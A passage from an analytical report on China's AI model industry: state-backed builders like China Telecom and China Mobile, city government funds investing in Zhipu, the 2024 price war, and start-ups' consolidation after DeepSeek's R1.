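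Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which is sponsored by a provincial-level government, was founded in March 2018, after Xi Jinping had given several talks on the importance of technology to the city and to Guangdong province. The laboratory worked with Huawei and others on PanGu-α, which had 207 billion parameters and ran on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. It then provided Ascend chips for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which had 260 billion parameters. One public laboratory helped two companies build very large general models within eight months in 2021. This may be reasonable for a supplier of computing power, but it did nothing to make the companies share a model. The laboratory's main contribution was early experience with Chinese chips, since only three of the 26 models in Ding and Xiao's sample explicitly used no Nvidia chips.

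The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city government backs, joined the rush with a model in June 2023. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor that the laboratory built with SenseTime, Fudan University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, although SenseTime already had its own model family. Outsiders used InternLM2 too. *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025) presents a project based on it and praises its ability to find a fact hidden in a text of 200,000 tokens. But the report also names Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek as outstanding open models, so PsyLite's developers had several alternatives.

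### China Telecom and Huawei's chips

In January 2024 China Telecom, a state-owned company, published its first TeleChat models, with 3, 7 and 12 billion parameters. According to *TeleChat Technical Report* (2024), they performed about as well as other open models of similar size. Anyone could already download those other models, so TeleChat was one of the clearest duplicates in the hundred model war. But China Telecom also published part of its training data, which many developers keep secret.

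China Telecom's later models had a clearer purpose. In 2024 the company announced that it had trained two models entirely on Chinese chips, TeleChat2-115B and an unnamed trillion-parameter model. It did not reveal which chips it had used for the larger one, according to Jiang's *China Telecom say AI model with 1 trillion parameters trained with Chinese chips*. The company said China had achieved "total self-sufficiency" in training language models, in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *One of the world's largest mobile networks*.

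*Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the smaller model. China Telecom trained it on 10 trillion tokens, using a cluster of 8,000 Ascend chips in Shanghai. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for every token. With 115 billion parameters, the model would therefore have needed about 7 × 10²⁴ calculations, more than a hundred times as many as PanGu-α. In the company's own tests, T1, a version that reasons at length before answering, beat OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o, though neither was OpenAI's best model by then.

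China Telecom then turned to mixture-of-experts models, which have many specialised parts but use only a few for each token. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) covers models from 105 billion to over a trillion parameters. Staff at Huawei and at China Telecom's AI institute, which belongs to the group's listed arm, wrote the report. In *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware*, RCR Wireless identified the chips used as Huawei's Ascend 910B. Huawei sells these chips, so it had its own reason to help a large customer succeed with them.

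China Telecom launched Xing4.1-Preview on 4 December 2026, as 杨 (2026) reported in *中国电信发布星辰大模型Xing4.1-Preview 芯片、框架、训练全流程国产化*. The model has 285 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. China Telecom designed it for coding and long agent tasks. In *中国电信Xing4.1-Preview*, 谭 (2026) places the launch in a wider contest among Chinese developers, who now compete over control of the underlying technology as well as size and basic performance.

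*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), from China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab, explains how the engineers fitted the model to 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. The 910C is fast at multiplying large grids of numbers but weaker at other calculations and at moving data to and from memory. Each layer of a network adds some of this slower work. In the engineers' tests, a design with 45 layers trained about 10 percent faster than one of similar total size with 60 narrower layers. In a separate test on 1,024 chips, changing how the model was divided among them raised training speed by about 14.5 percent.

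In *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 compares the report to a construction drawing for others who want to train models on Chinese chips. Such instructions may be more useful to China than the model itself, because many local computing centres have Chinese chips that few developers know how to use.

Other companies also trained models on Chinese chips. Huawei did so again with *Pangu Ultra* (2025). 정 (2026) reported in *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* that ByteDance had used Chinese chips to pre-train its Seed-OSS model, and that the delivery company Meituan had trained its LongCat 2.0 on 50,000 of them by June 2026. Meituan's cluster was six times the size of China Telecom's. That same month, Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training,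 so it evidently remained hard for all but a few large companies.

### China Mobile's Jiutian

China Mobile launched its general model, Jiutian, in October 2023. It had trained the model on more than 2 trillion tokens and given it specialist knowledge of eight industries, including telecommunications, energy and steel, according to the *Global Times*. The newspaper presented the model as a step towards self-reliance in core technology but did not name the chips used to train it. It also reported support from two other big state companies, one in shipping and one in railway construction.

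By 2025 the team had worked on AI for telecommunications for 12 years, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Innovation platform for smart tech launched* (2025). Jiutian was the first model from a centrally owned state company to get the internet regulator's approval for both its service and its algorithm. In July 2025 China Mobile set up a separate company for the model.

By July 2026 China Mobile had developed over 50 industry-specific models and carried out more than 5,000 AI projects, The Star reported in *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026). A 35-billion-parameter version of Jiutian ranked second among lightweight models on international benchmark lists. The company had 107 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity, about 5 percent of the national total if both figures use the same measure. It is unclear how many of the projects run on Jiutian, since China Mobile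 also sells access to other companies' models.

Foreign demand looks weak. China Mobile has published several small models for mathematics, code and data analysis, but Opper, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, offers none of them.

### After DeepSeek's R1

After January 2025 all of these organisations could have used R1 instead of training general models of their own. They responded in different ways.

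| Builder | Models since R1 | Starting point | Training chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom | TeleChat3 (December 2025), Xing4.1-Preview (December 2026) | Trained from scratch, the latter with designs from DeepSeek | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C |
| China Mobile | Jiutian reasoning model (April 2025), Jiutian 35B (by July 2026) | Its own model line | Not disclosed |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Intern-S1 (August 2025), Intern-S1-Pro (March 2026) | Alibaba's open Qwen3 | Probably Nvidia for Intern-S1 |
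| Peng Cheng Laboratory and Tsinghua | Kaiyuan-2B (December 2025) | Trained from scratch, with a modified Qwen3 design | Huawei Ascend 910A |

The Shanghai laboratory changed its approach the most. It had trained its own general models since 2023, but *Intern-S1* (2025) describes a model that began as Alibaba's Qwen3. The laboratory trained it further on 5 trillion tokens, more than half of them scientific, and added components for reading images, molecular formulas and signals such as earthquake records. Its researchers reasoned that open models had nearly caught up with closed ones on popular tasks but still lagged in science.

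The extra training was substantial. By the same rule of thumb, it took about 8 × 10²³ calculations, roughly an eighth of what TeleChat2-115B needed. Most of the effort went into abilities that Qwen3 lacked. The engineers used FlashAttention-3, software for a generation of Nvidia chips, so independence from foreign hardware was probably not a priority.

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports that the laboratory then expanded Intern-S1 to a trillion parameters and trained it on another 6 trillion tokens. The new model handles more than 100 specialised scientific tasks and beat models built specifically for several of them. The largest model from a publicly funded laboratory in Shanghai therefore derives from a private company's free model.

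Peng Cheng Laboratory and Tsinghua did train a model from scratch, but Kaiyuan-2B is small, with only 2 billion parameters. Companies that publish a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) usually keep the training data and methods secret, so university researchers cannot study how good models are made. *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for building Kaiyuan-2B. The team published the weights, data and code, and showed how to keep training stable on the Ascend 910A, an older chip that handles only a narrow range of numbers at its usual precision. As a product, Kaiyuan-2B does little that other small models cannot, but the researchers could not have answered their questions by downloading Qwen.

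The Beijing academy also helps other model builders through its FlagOS software, which lets developers run one model on different makers' chips. FlagOS supports 35 AI chips from 21 manufacturers, 정 reports. It could help some of the idle local computing centres.

China Telecom kept training from scratch but borrowed freely from private rivals. Its Xing4.1-Preview uses a DeepSeek method in which the model looks back at only a selected part of a long text. Openly published methods saved China Telecom some research, but it still built its own model. In September 2026 the company released a smaller model for devices. A month later its AI subsidiary agreed to put small models from ModelBest, a Beijing start-up, into phones, computers and cars, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Telecom Just Made a Massive AI Bet* (2026). The agreement suggests that even a company committed to building its own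 models will use someone else's where it suits the product better.

China Mobile adopted DeepSeek's models while continuing to develop its own. Within four weeks of R1's release, its Shanxi branch had adopted DeepSeek's models and announced that it was the first in the province to do so fully, China Daily reported in *CMCC Shanxi fully integrates DeepSeek* (2025). In April the parent company launched its own Jiutian reasoning model, according to 海峡都市报's *“AI+”再升级！中国移动发布全栈AI科技矩阵 赋能数字未来* (2025). In October it promised to double its total investment in AI by the end of 2028 and lift Jiutian into the global top tier, China Daily reported.

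China Mobile now runs a platform with more than 300 models, including its own Jiutian, DeepSeek and Qwen. The platform chooses a model for each request and reuses earlier results, which cuts the cost per token by about 30 percent, according to 新华网's *中国移动亮相2026MWC上海展 好网络筑牢数智底座* (2026). The company's chairman, Chen Zhongyue, called this business a "token supermarket" in a June 2026 speech, 东方财富网 reported. China Mobile can profit from other companies' models on the platform, so the platform gives it little commercial reason to need Jiutian.

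### Who decided

The central government publicly encouraged China Mobile's work on AI models. Zhuang Shuxin, secretary general of the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees centrally owned companies, helped launch the company's Jiutian model in 2023, according to Moomoo (2023). China Mobile presented its October 2025 plan as a response to the State Council's "AI Plus" policy of spreading AI through the economy. 环球网's *中国移动发布“AI+”行动计划升级暨“AI+”生态联盟* (2025) called the company part of the "national team" of state-owned AI companies. Zhuang's role in the launch shows official approval, but not who first proposed the model or whether managers could have refused.

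Researchers at the laboratories gave scientific reasons for their choices, and outsiders can't easily judge how much sponsors influenced them. The two phone companies answer to the central government, which had made self-reliance in technology a national goal, so their general models don't look like the result of mayors copying one another.

SASAC has also encouraged state-owned companies to share. It guides Huanxin, a platform led by China Mobile that gives companies, universities and individual developers access to Chinese models and chips, according to China Daily. More than 90 companies and 50 universities had joined by July 2025. But a shared platform can still host duplicate models, and both phone companies kept training their own.

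### Whether the state needed its own models

Security is the most common argument for a state model. China Mobile advertises Jiutian as "safe and trusted", which should appeal to government offices and state companies with confidential data. But they don't need a state-built model to keep their data private, because they can run an open one on their own servers. China Mobile's Shanxi branch planned to use DeepSeek with its private data.

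A better security argument is that a model's builder knows what went into its training. Luo and colleagues point out that companies that give away a model's weights often withhold its data and methods. This limits how well users can check what the model learned. The argument supports having one model with a known history for sensitive work, though that model need not be the best at everything.

State builders also offer protection if private companies stop giving their models away. Users could keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would become outdated. State builders offer similar protection if Chinese companies lose access to American chips. In November 2026, 정 reports, the United States extended its controls to Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad. China Telecom can now train a large model without American chips, but so can Meituan and ByteDance,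 which weakens the case for paying a state company to maintain the same ability.

Trained staff are a more lasting benefit. He Zhongjiang and Li Xuelong worked on both the 12-billion-parameter TeleChat of early 2024 and the 115-billion-parameter models that followed, and the company's models had passed a trillion parameters by the end of 2025. Renting access to someone else's model does not teach people to run thousands of chips together. But a team can learn without starting from scratch, as the Shanghai laboratory did when it gained experience with very large training runs while building on Qwen.

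Crypto News Navigator, a weak source, reported that China Telecom's TeleChat3 lagged behind OpenAI's free GPT-OSS-120B. China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview did much better in November 2026. 量子位 reports that it came third for coding in SuperCLUE, a Chinese set of tests, ten points ahead of a DeepSeek V4 Flash model in fourth place. It also tied for third at agent tasks, 0.4 points behind the leader. China Telecom has therefore caught up with some strong private models, but these scores do not show that customers needed another one.

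There is less evidence about how much these models are used. GSMA's *Operator Best Practices AI Large Model Empowering Verticals Use Cases 2025* (2025) says that Chinese phone companies have moved from trials to routine use of AI with customers such as hospitals and governments. But GSMA is the phone industry's trade association, and the AI in use could as easily be DeepSeek as the companies' own Jiutian or TeleChat.

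Even if the state needs a general model under its own control, security justifies only one, with perhaps a second as a reserve. It is not a reason for two companies under the same supervisor to each finance a separate line of models and aim for the top of the same rankings.

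## Zhipu: a model company funded by several competing cities

Most Chinese cities had no laboratory or phone company that could train a general model, but they could buy a stake in a company that was already training one. Between November 2024 and May 2025, funds financed mostly by governments in six cities invested 3.9 billion yuan in Zhipu, a private developer in Beijing that also calls itself Z.ai. This was nearly half of the 8.4 billion yuan that Zhipu raised before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology.

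### From Tsinghua to the city funds

Zhipu began at Tsinghua University in June 2019, according to Caixin's *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025). Tang Jie, a co-founder, is a professor at the university. The company first earned steady income from knowledge graphs, databases that record how people, companies and facts are connected. It started work on its general GLM models in 2020, well before the rush of 2023, and in 2022 it released GLM-130B, an open model with 130 billion parameters.

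For five years most of Zhipu's money came from private investors. The venture capital firms Legend Capital and Qiming invested early, Meituan put in 300 million yuan in 2023, and Tencent contributed 200 million yuan to a funding round that closed in August 2024. Some of this money was partly public, however. A state body in Kunshan, a city near Shanghai, supplied 30 percent of one of Qiming's funds, and an agency of Hunan province controlled another early investor.

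City funds provided 200 million of the 1.36 billion yuan Zhipu raised in its November 2024 round. In the last round before the listing, they provided 3.7 billion of 4.38 billion yuan, or about 85 percent. The table uses figures from Zhipu's prospectus.

| City | Government behind the fund | Investment completed | Million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin | Wuqing district | December 2024 | 950 |
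| Beijing | Haidian district | December 2024 | 500 |
| Beijing | Daxing district | December 2024 | 300 |
| Beijing | City government | November 2024 and May 2025 | 400 |
| Zhuhai | City government | May 2025 | 500 |
| Shanghai | Pudong district | May 2025 | 500 |
| Hangzhou | City government and Shangcheng district | May 2025 | 450 |
| Chengdu | High-tech zone | May 2025 | 300 |

The largest investment came from a fund in Tianjin, which received less attention in 2025 than Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai. A private manager runs the fund, and companies owned by Wuqing district supplied two thirds of its money.

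Press reports gave higher totals. Caixin put Zhipu's funding by July 2025 at more than 10 billion yuan, and Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, had already put it at over 16 billion in April. One difference involves two state investors from Pudong. DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* (2025) reported that they announced an investment of 1 billion yuan at a Zhipu event on 2 July, but the prospectus records only 500 million from their joint fund. The other half may have been promised for later, so such announcements don't reliably show what a city has paid.

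### How a city fund buys shares

Two companies controlled by Pudong's state-asset commission supplied nearly all the money for the Pudong fund. A manager with a 0.2 percent stake runs it. The fund paid Zhipu 500 million yuan for new shares, about 2 percent of the company. Zhipu could spend the money on salaries, chips or anything else in an annual budget its investors had approved.

A compute voucher is far smaller than Pudong's investment and gives the city no share in the company. Pudong invested 250 times the yearly maximum that a company could get from Beijing's 2024 voucher. But Pudong can sell its shares one day, perhaps at a profit, while a city gets voucher money back only if the company breaks the rules.

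A city that buys shares is subsidizing the company only if it pays more or accepts worse terms than a private investor would. In the last round, the city funds paid about 60.5 yuan a share, the same price as Legend Capital and the venture capital arm of the computer maker Lenovo. That was 41 percent more than investors had paid in the previous round. The shared price suggests that the cities did not overpay, but the evidence is weak, because private investors bought few of the shares and might not have paid that price for the whole round.

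Investors also got the usual venture capital protections, including priority if the company closed and, most importantly, the right to make Zhipu buy back their shares. Zhipu recorded the shares with these rights as a debt, which had reached 9.6 billion yuan by June 2025. The investors gave up the buyback right just before Zhipu applied to list on 30 June, but they would have regained it if the application had failed or Zhipu had not listed within twelve months.

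This gave the company a strong reason to list quickly. The threat was less severe than it looks, though, because investors who all demanded their money at once would have bankrupted Zhipu and lost most of what they had put in. The company had only about 3.2 billion yuan in cash, deposits and short-term investments.

Zhuhai's fund invested more gradually. It lent Zhipu 100 million yuan in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, and another 400 million in March. Both loans converted into shares in May. Lenovo's venture arm made the same kind of loan in February, so the arrangement was not a special favour from a city.

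### What the cities got

A city may want things from a company that a private fund would not ask for, such as a local subsidiary, jobs, taxes or a model adapted to local industry. By the end of 2025 Zhipu had a subsidiary named after each city outside Beijing whose fund appears in the table (Tianjin, Hangzhou, Chengdu, Zhuhai and Shanghai). It also had subsidiaries named after Shenzhen, Nanjing and Huangshi, so a city did not have to invest on this scale to get one.

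The clearest sign of a bargain is in Tianjin. Zhipu founded a subsidiary there in October 2024 with 950 million yuan of registered capital, the amount an owner commits to pay in. Two months later, the Tianjin fund completed an investment of the same amount. A Beijing subsidiary from September 2024 has a registered capital of 300 million yuan, which matches the amount Daxing district's fund invested in December. These matches do not prove that the funds required the subsidiaries, but the one in Tianjin is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

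At least some of this money was real. The parent company's investment in its subsidiaries rose from 94 million yuan at the end of 2023 to 1.19 billion in June 2025. These accounts do not show how much the subsidiaries spent locally or what they spent it on.

Each city probably gained few jobs from Zhipu. Caixin put the company's whole workforce at about 2,000 in mid-2025, and most of those employees would have worked outside any given city. Zhipu was also losing money, so it had no profits to tax, and officials who wanted tax revenue soon would have chosen a different company.

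The cities did get publicity, and several places could take credit for the same company, which is harder to do with a computing centre. Zhipu was the first company to list with general AI models as its main business, and in *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) the Beijing government said that the listing put the city "at the forefront of the global large AI model race". The Nantong government (2026) used the listing to promote a fund in its Chongchuan district that invests through other funds. In *數碼港企業智譜港交所上市成「全球大模型第一股」市值破 528 億* (2026), Cyberport, a government-owned technology park in Hong Kong, presented Zhipu's success as a result of its own work. Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, thanked the Hong Kong government in the same press release.

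Rivalry for promotion explains little of this pattern. The six cities are in six different provincial-level regions, so their mayors do not usually compete for the same posts. Haidian and Daxing fit the theory better, because both are districts of Beijing and they invested in the same month. But the city's own fund invested too, and the two districts may simply have followed it.

The cities have also made a large profit on paper. At the 31 August 2026 share price, Pudong's shares were worth about HK$9.9 billion, roughly 17 times what the fund had paid. But no pre-listing investor can sell until January 2027, and the price had already fallen about 60 percent from its June peak.

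### One model builder with many backers

The six cities paid for one company's work. Had each founded its own model company, they would have duplicated model building, and an equal split of the 3.9 billion yuan would have given each company 650 million, less than a third of what Zhipu spent on research in 2024 alone. Any duplication under the actual arrangement was more likely to be in offices and staff across several cities than in training runs.

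Funding of this kind can concentrate an industry, because a leading company that collects money from many cities can outspend its smaller rivals. But it does not give any city much control. After the listing, the city funds together held about 15 percent of Zhipu and none held more than 4 percent, while the founders and their staff shareholding vehicles held about 30 percent. No single city could have forced Zhipu to move its headquarters or merge with a local company.

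A city can still cause duplication by backing companies that compete with each other. Former Microsoft employees founded StepFun in Shanghai in April 2023, and its backers include Tencent, Qiming and a state investment company owned by the city. StepFun released a trillion-parameter model in July 2024 and has continued to build general models, most recently Step 5 Preview in September 2026. In backing StepFun, Shanghai supported a local company, as cities usually do, but its Pudong district also invested in Zhipu. Public money from one city therefore supported two builders of general models. Tencent and Qiming also invested in both companies, with mostly private money.

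### Research spending, losses and the listing

Zhipu's research spending grew much faster than its revenue until 2025. The figures below are in millions of yuan. The revenue and research figures up to 2024 also appear in Zhitongcaijing's *IPO News* (2025), and the 2026 figures also appear in 杨's *智谱 2026 年上半年归母亏损 20.71 亿元，同比亏损收窄 12.1%* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Research and development | Net loss |
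|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57 | 84 | 144 |
| 2023 | 125 | 529 | 788 |
| 2024 | 312 | 2,195 | 2,958 |
| First half of 2025 | 191 | 1,595 | 2,358 |
| First half of 2026 | 954 | 2,131 | 2,071 |

Zhipu's loss shrank in 2026 partly because of accounting. Before the listing, Zhipu had to record a loss whenever the value of its investors' buyback rights rose. Excluding this and similar items, the half-year loss grew from 1.75 billion to 1.96 billion yuan, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). By this measure, Zhipu lost about 2.1 yuan for each yuan of revenue, down from 9.2 a year earlier.

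Its main source of revenue has also changed. In the first half of 2025, about 85 percent of revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines. A year later, 86.5 percent came from customers who paid to use the models over the internet, many of them to write code. Before research costs, Zhipu had been selling this service at a slight loss, but it now kept about a quarter of the revenue. Huxiu calculates from the company's statements that Zhipu earned about 900 million yuan in August 2026, almost as much as in the first half of the year.

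Zhipu first prepared to list in mainland China, then chose Hong Kong, whose rules let technology companies list while still losing money. It sold its shares at HK$116.20 each and raised HK$4.17 billion after costs. Jiemian's *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong* reports that small investors applied for 1,159 times the shares on offer to them, but that portion was at first only about 5 percent of the sale. Eleven large investors, including an insurance company, had already agreed to buy nearly 70 percent of the shares in the sale.

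The share price then rose to HK$2,980 in June 2026 and fell to HK$1,195 by the end of August. Zhipu sold more shares in July for HK$31.4 billion, according to its lawyers, Linklaters (2026). It also plans to raise 15 billion yuan in Shanghai. Bamboo Works' *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return* notes that this sum is more than 20 times Zhipu's 2025 revenue and that the company seems to be stockpiling money for a long contest.

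Zhipu has kept releasing models since the listing, including GLM-5.2 and, in August, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. 信報財經新聞's *智譜半年虧損輕微收窄至20億人民幣* reports that the company is now training a larger model on the same new design. *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) describes the company as putting artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can) ahead of quick profits.

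### Rescue or delay

City money probably kept Zhipu going in its existing form. In June 2025 the company had 3.2 billion yuan, less than the 3.7 billion that city funds had invested since December. Without that money, it would have had to find other investors, cut its research, merge or close.

It is less clear that private investors had lost interest. They supplied little of the last round, and the cities may have stepped in because others were cautious. The cities' eagerness may also have made the shares too expensive for private funds, as the price had just risen by 41 percent. Seven months after the round closed, investors in Hong Kong paid nearly twice as much per share.

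The opposite view is that the cities spared Zhipu a decision it should have faced. Half of their money arrived after DeepSeek released R1, when developers could already download R1 or Alibaba's Qwen, so another general model was close to a duplicate. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warned in February 2026 that state-driven growth in Chinese AI could lead to fragmentation and overcapacity. State shareholders who want a local success may also be slow to push for a merger that would close their local subsidiary. That reluctance would be a mild form of the soft budget constraint, although the buyback rights put more pressure on Zhipu than a state-owned computing centre usually faces.

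In early 2025 the case for a merger was strong, and Zhipu's losses alone would have justified one. The growth in paying customers since then supports the cities' decision, because people do not usually pay for a model when a free one works as well. But one success is weak evidence of how well cities choose companies. These funds also invested late, after Tencent, Meituan and others had already chosen Zhipu.

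The cities' money matters much less to Zhipu now. Its July 2026 share sale alone raised about seven times what all the city funds had invested. If its losses continue, Zhipu will depend mainly on stock-market investors, who can sell at any time.

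## From price war to consolidation: what became of the model builders

Chinese investors and journalists called the start-ups Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI the "six tigers" of large language models. By early 2024, investors valued each of them at more than a billion dollars. Baichuan and 01.AI had stopped competing in general models by the spring of 2025, though neither closed. The other four were still releasing general models in 2026.

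### Early warnings and an early sale

Investors expected a shake-out almost from the start. In September 2023, when China had at least 130 models, The Japan Times reported warnings that one was imminent because of rising costs and pressure to make a profit. A few months later, Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, said the market was in a "qualifying round", according to Osawa and Yang in *Chinese VC and AI Founder Predicts Shakeout in China's AI Sector*. Lee had just raised money at a valuation of $1 billion.

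One well-funded company had already been sold. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, announced in February 2023 that he was putting $50 million into a start-up meant to become China's OpenAI. The company, Light Years Beyond, bought a small AI developer called OneFlow in March and soon had about 70 staff. On 26 June Wang gave up his remaining posts at Meituan because of poor health, and three days later Meituan announced that it was buying his start-up, as Yicai Global's *China’s Meituan Buys Co-Founder’s AI Startup for USD285 Million* (2023) and TechNode (2023) reported.

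Meituan bought Light Years Beyond for $234 million in cash and took on about $50 million of debt. This was roughly what the company held in cash, so Meituan got the team for almost nothing and the investors got their money back, according to AVCJ, a publication on Asian private equity. The sale is weak evidence about competition, since a founder's illness ended the company before it had released a major model. But it shows that a duplicate model builder could close at little cost if it had spent little on training. Meituan later built its own large models.

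### The price cuts of May 2024

In mid-May 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its best Doubao model at 0.0008 yuan per thousand tokens, which it said was 99 percent below the industry average. On 21 May Alibaba cut some prices by up to 97 percent, and a few hours later Baidu made two of its smaller models free for business customers. iFlytek followed the next day. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) compared the cuts with earlier price wars over electric cars and cloud computing.

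The new prices looked like this when converted to a common unit:

| Developer | Model | Yuan per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | Free |
| ByteDance | Doubao Pro | 0.8 |
| iFlytek | Spark | 21 |
| Zhipu | GLM-4 (price unchanged) | 100 |

The figure for Zhipu comes from Wang Fei and Wang Yuxia (2024), who analysed the price war for the CCID think tank. A customer who used a billion tokens a month would have paid ByteDance 800 yuan and Zhipu 100,000. A start-up would have had trouble justifying a price 125 times as high, although the models were not equally good and Zhipu cut the price of a cheaper model.

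ByteDance gave up very little money. China used about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, and a day's tokens would have cost 80,000 yuan at the Doubao price. The big companies could also earn the money back from other services. Baidu gave away its small models but still charged customers of its cloud platform for fine-tuning, deployment and data management. Start-ups without a cloud business did not have this income.

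Wang and Wang give three reasons for the cuts: lower costs, the hope of collecting useful data from more users, and competition for customers among companies whose models had become hard to tell apart. Baidu reported that the cost of running its Ernie models had fallen to 1 percent of its original level, and a company whose costs drop by 99 percent can cut its prices by nearly as much without selling at a loss. OpenAI had also lowered its prices four times. So the price war partly reflected ordinary technical progress, which would have reached customers more slowly with only two or three sellers.

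They also expected the cuts to squeeze start-ups, which would run out of cash if they matched the new prices and lose customers if they didn't. Launching early gave little protection. Baidu launched its chatbot five months before ByteDance, but by May 2024 ByteDance's had more regular users on iPhones.

### 01.AI gives up very large models

In October 2024 Lee told TMTPost (2024) that fewer companies would train foundation models in future because of the cost. He did not think this threatened the six leading start-ups, because he believed they could find the money and chips if they had enough talent and determination. His own company had just released Yi-Lightning, which he called the best model in China and the sixth best in the world.

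Two months later, in mid-December, 01.AI told its pre-training and infrastructure teams, which had built the model, that it was breaking them up. By the end of the month, Alibaba had made offers to both teams. 01.AI had already lost two senior people in August, when Huang Wenhao, its head of pre-training, left for ByteDance and a colleague returned to a property company.

Accounts of what happened to the staff differ. The Chinese outlet 36Kr, as cited by TechNode (2025), reported that 01.AI had laid off both teams, including people in Silicon Valley. Sources told Wu and Lu (2025) of the business news group Yicai that Alibaba Cloud and 01.AI had agreed on a price for about 60 people. Lee denied selling anyone. He said that staff who wanted to work on very large models had joined an Alibaba-led laboratory that the two companies were setting up together. Whichever version is right, the people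 moved from 01.AI to a larger company that was still training such models.

Lee explained the decision in an interview on 7 January 2025, which KrASIA published in English as *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*. He said that only technology giants could bear the cost of very large models, and that the gains from making models bigger were shrinking. 01.AI would build nothing larger than Yi-Lightning and wanted to concentrate on models for particular industries. It had earned more than 100 million yuan in 2024, about 70 percent of it from business customers. Because Alibaba was one of its main investors, 01.AI could more easily leave the expensive work to Alibaba.

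The interview took place 13 days before DeepSeek released R1. 01.AI had decided to stop building very large models before that release, although many later accounts describe the company as a casualty of DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's R1 pushed 01.AI further away from training its own models. According to The Decoder, Chinese chief executives began asking the company for DeepSeek's models in late January, and Lee made them its main focus. 01.AI, which had about 200 employees, planned to adapt them for customers in finance, games and law. Lee had still planned in January to train smaller models, but by March he was mostly adapting DeepSeek's. He said that only a company with hundreds of millions of users could justify training a foundation model.

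01.AI also split off parts of its business. It set up a separate company for AI games in September 2024. Pandaily's *01.AI Plans to Split the Digital Human Business* reported that it later separated its work on digital humans (computer-generated presenters) and shut down some projects. Lee described a hard budget constraint for new units. He said he would first ask investors whether they wanted one, because a unit that nobody would fund could not survive on its own.

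### DeepSeek's R1 and Baichuan's turn to medicine

DeepSeek was attached to a hedge fund and was not one of the six tigers. After it released R1 on 20 January 2025, companies with average general models had to compete with a better one that anyone could download for free, and cutting prices could not make them competitive.

The other start-ups responded quickly. Moonshot had released a reasoning model, K1.5, at almost the same time as R1, and in February it published some of its technical methods. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said in an interview that if he could start again he would have chosen open source from the first day (The Korea Times, 2025). Osawa, in *DeepSeek's Success Contrasts With China AI Startups' Struggles*, wrote that the six faced a real test of survival.

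Baichuan changed its business the most. By May 2024 it had released four generations of its general model. In March 2025 it dismissed its team for financial customers to concentrate on medicine. On 10 April, the company's second anniversary, its founder, Wang Xiaochuan, published an open letter confirming that Baichuan would focus on tools for diagnosis, treatment and medical research. Bloomberg's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025) presents the shift as a way to survive in a market that DeepSeek had transformed.

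The timing supports Bloomberg's explanation, though Baichuan had already called medicine its core business in March. Competition may have ruled out the alternatives to a plan that Wang preferred anyway.

Baichuan kept training models from scratch when it turned to medicine. Its researchers trained the M1 series on 20 trillion tokens of general and medical text because they thought fine-tuning a general model gave it too shallow a knowledge of medicine. That is twice as much text as China Telecom used for its 115-billion-parameter model. If Baichuan's researchers were right, M1 was not a duplicate, since no existing model could do the same work.

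In August 2025, after months of silence, Baichuan released M2, an open model that hospitals can run on their own machines. Zhang (2025) reports in *China's Baichuan Intelligence Launches Medical AI Model That Outperforms OpenAI* that M2 beat OpenAI on an important benchmark. Zhang also cites a forecast that China's market for AI in healthcare will grow from $1.2 billion in 2023 to $42.5 billion in 2033. Even if that forecast is much too optimistic, Baichuan had found customers who needed more than a free general chatbot.

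By then people in the industry expected very few foundation model builders to remain. Li Feifei, a vice president of Alibaba Cloud, predicted in February 2025 that only a handful of companies worldwide would continue large-scale pre-training, which he described as burning money, according to TMTPost's *AI Enters 'System Battle' Phase, Pretraining to Become an Oligopoly* (2025). Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025) reported that in March Lee named DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance as the three likely Chinese survivors. Both men had an interest in their forecasts. Li's employer would be one of the few left, and Lee's company had Alibaba as an investor and was selling services based on DeepSeek.

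### Moonshot, MiniMax and the return of investors

Neither Moonshot nor MiniMax appeared on Lee's list of survivors. Both followed DeepSeek in giving away their models' weights, MiniMax with M1 in June 2025 and Moonshot with Kimi K2 in July. MiniMax then pursued a stock market listing in Hong Kong, as Zhipu did. Around the Lunar New Year of 2026, the two of them, along with Alibaba and ByteDance, released or upgraded models. Li called this the most concentrated round of launches in the Chinese market so far in *Billions in cash, trillions in tokens*.

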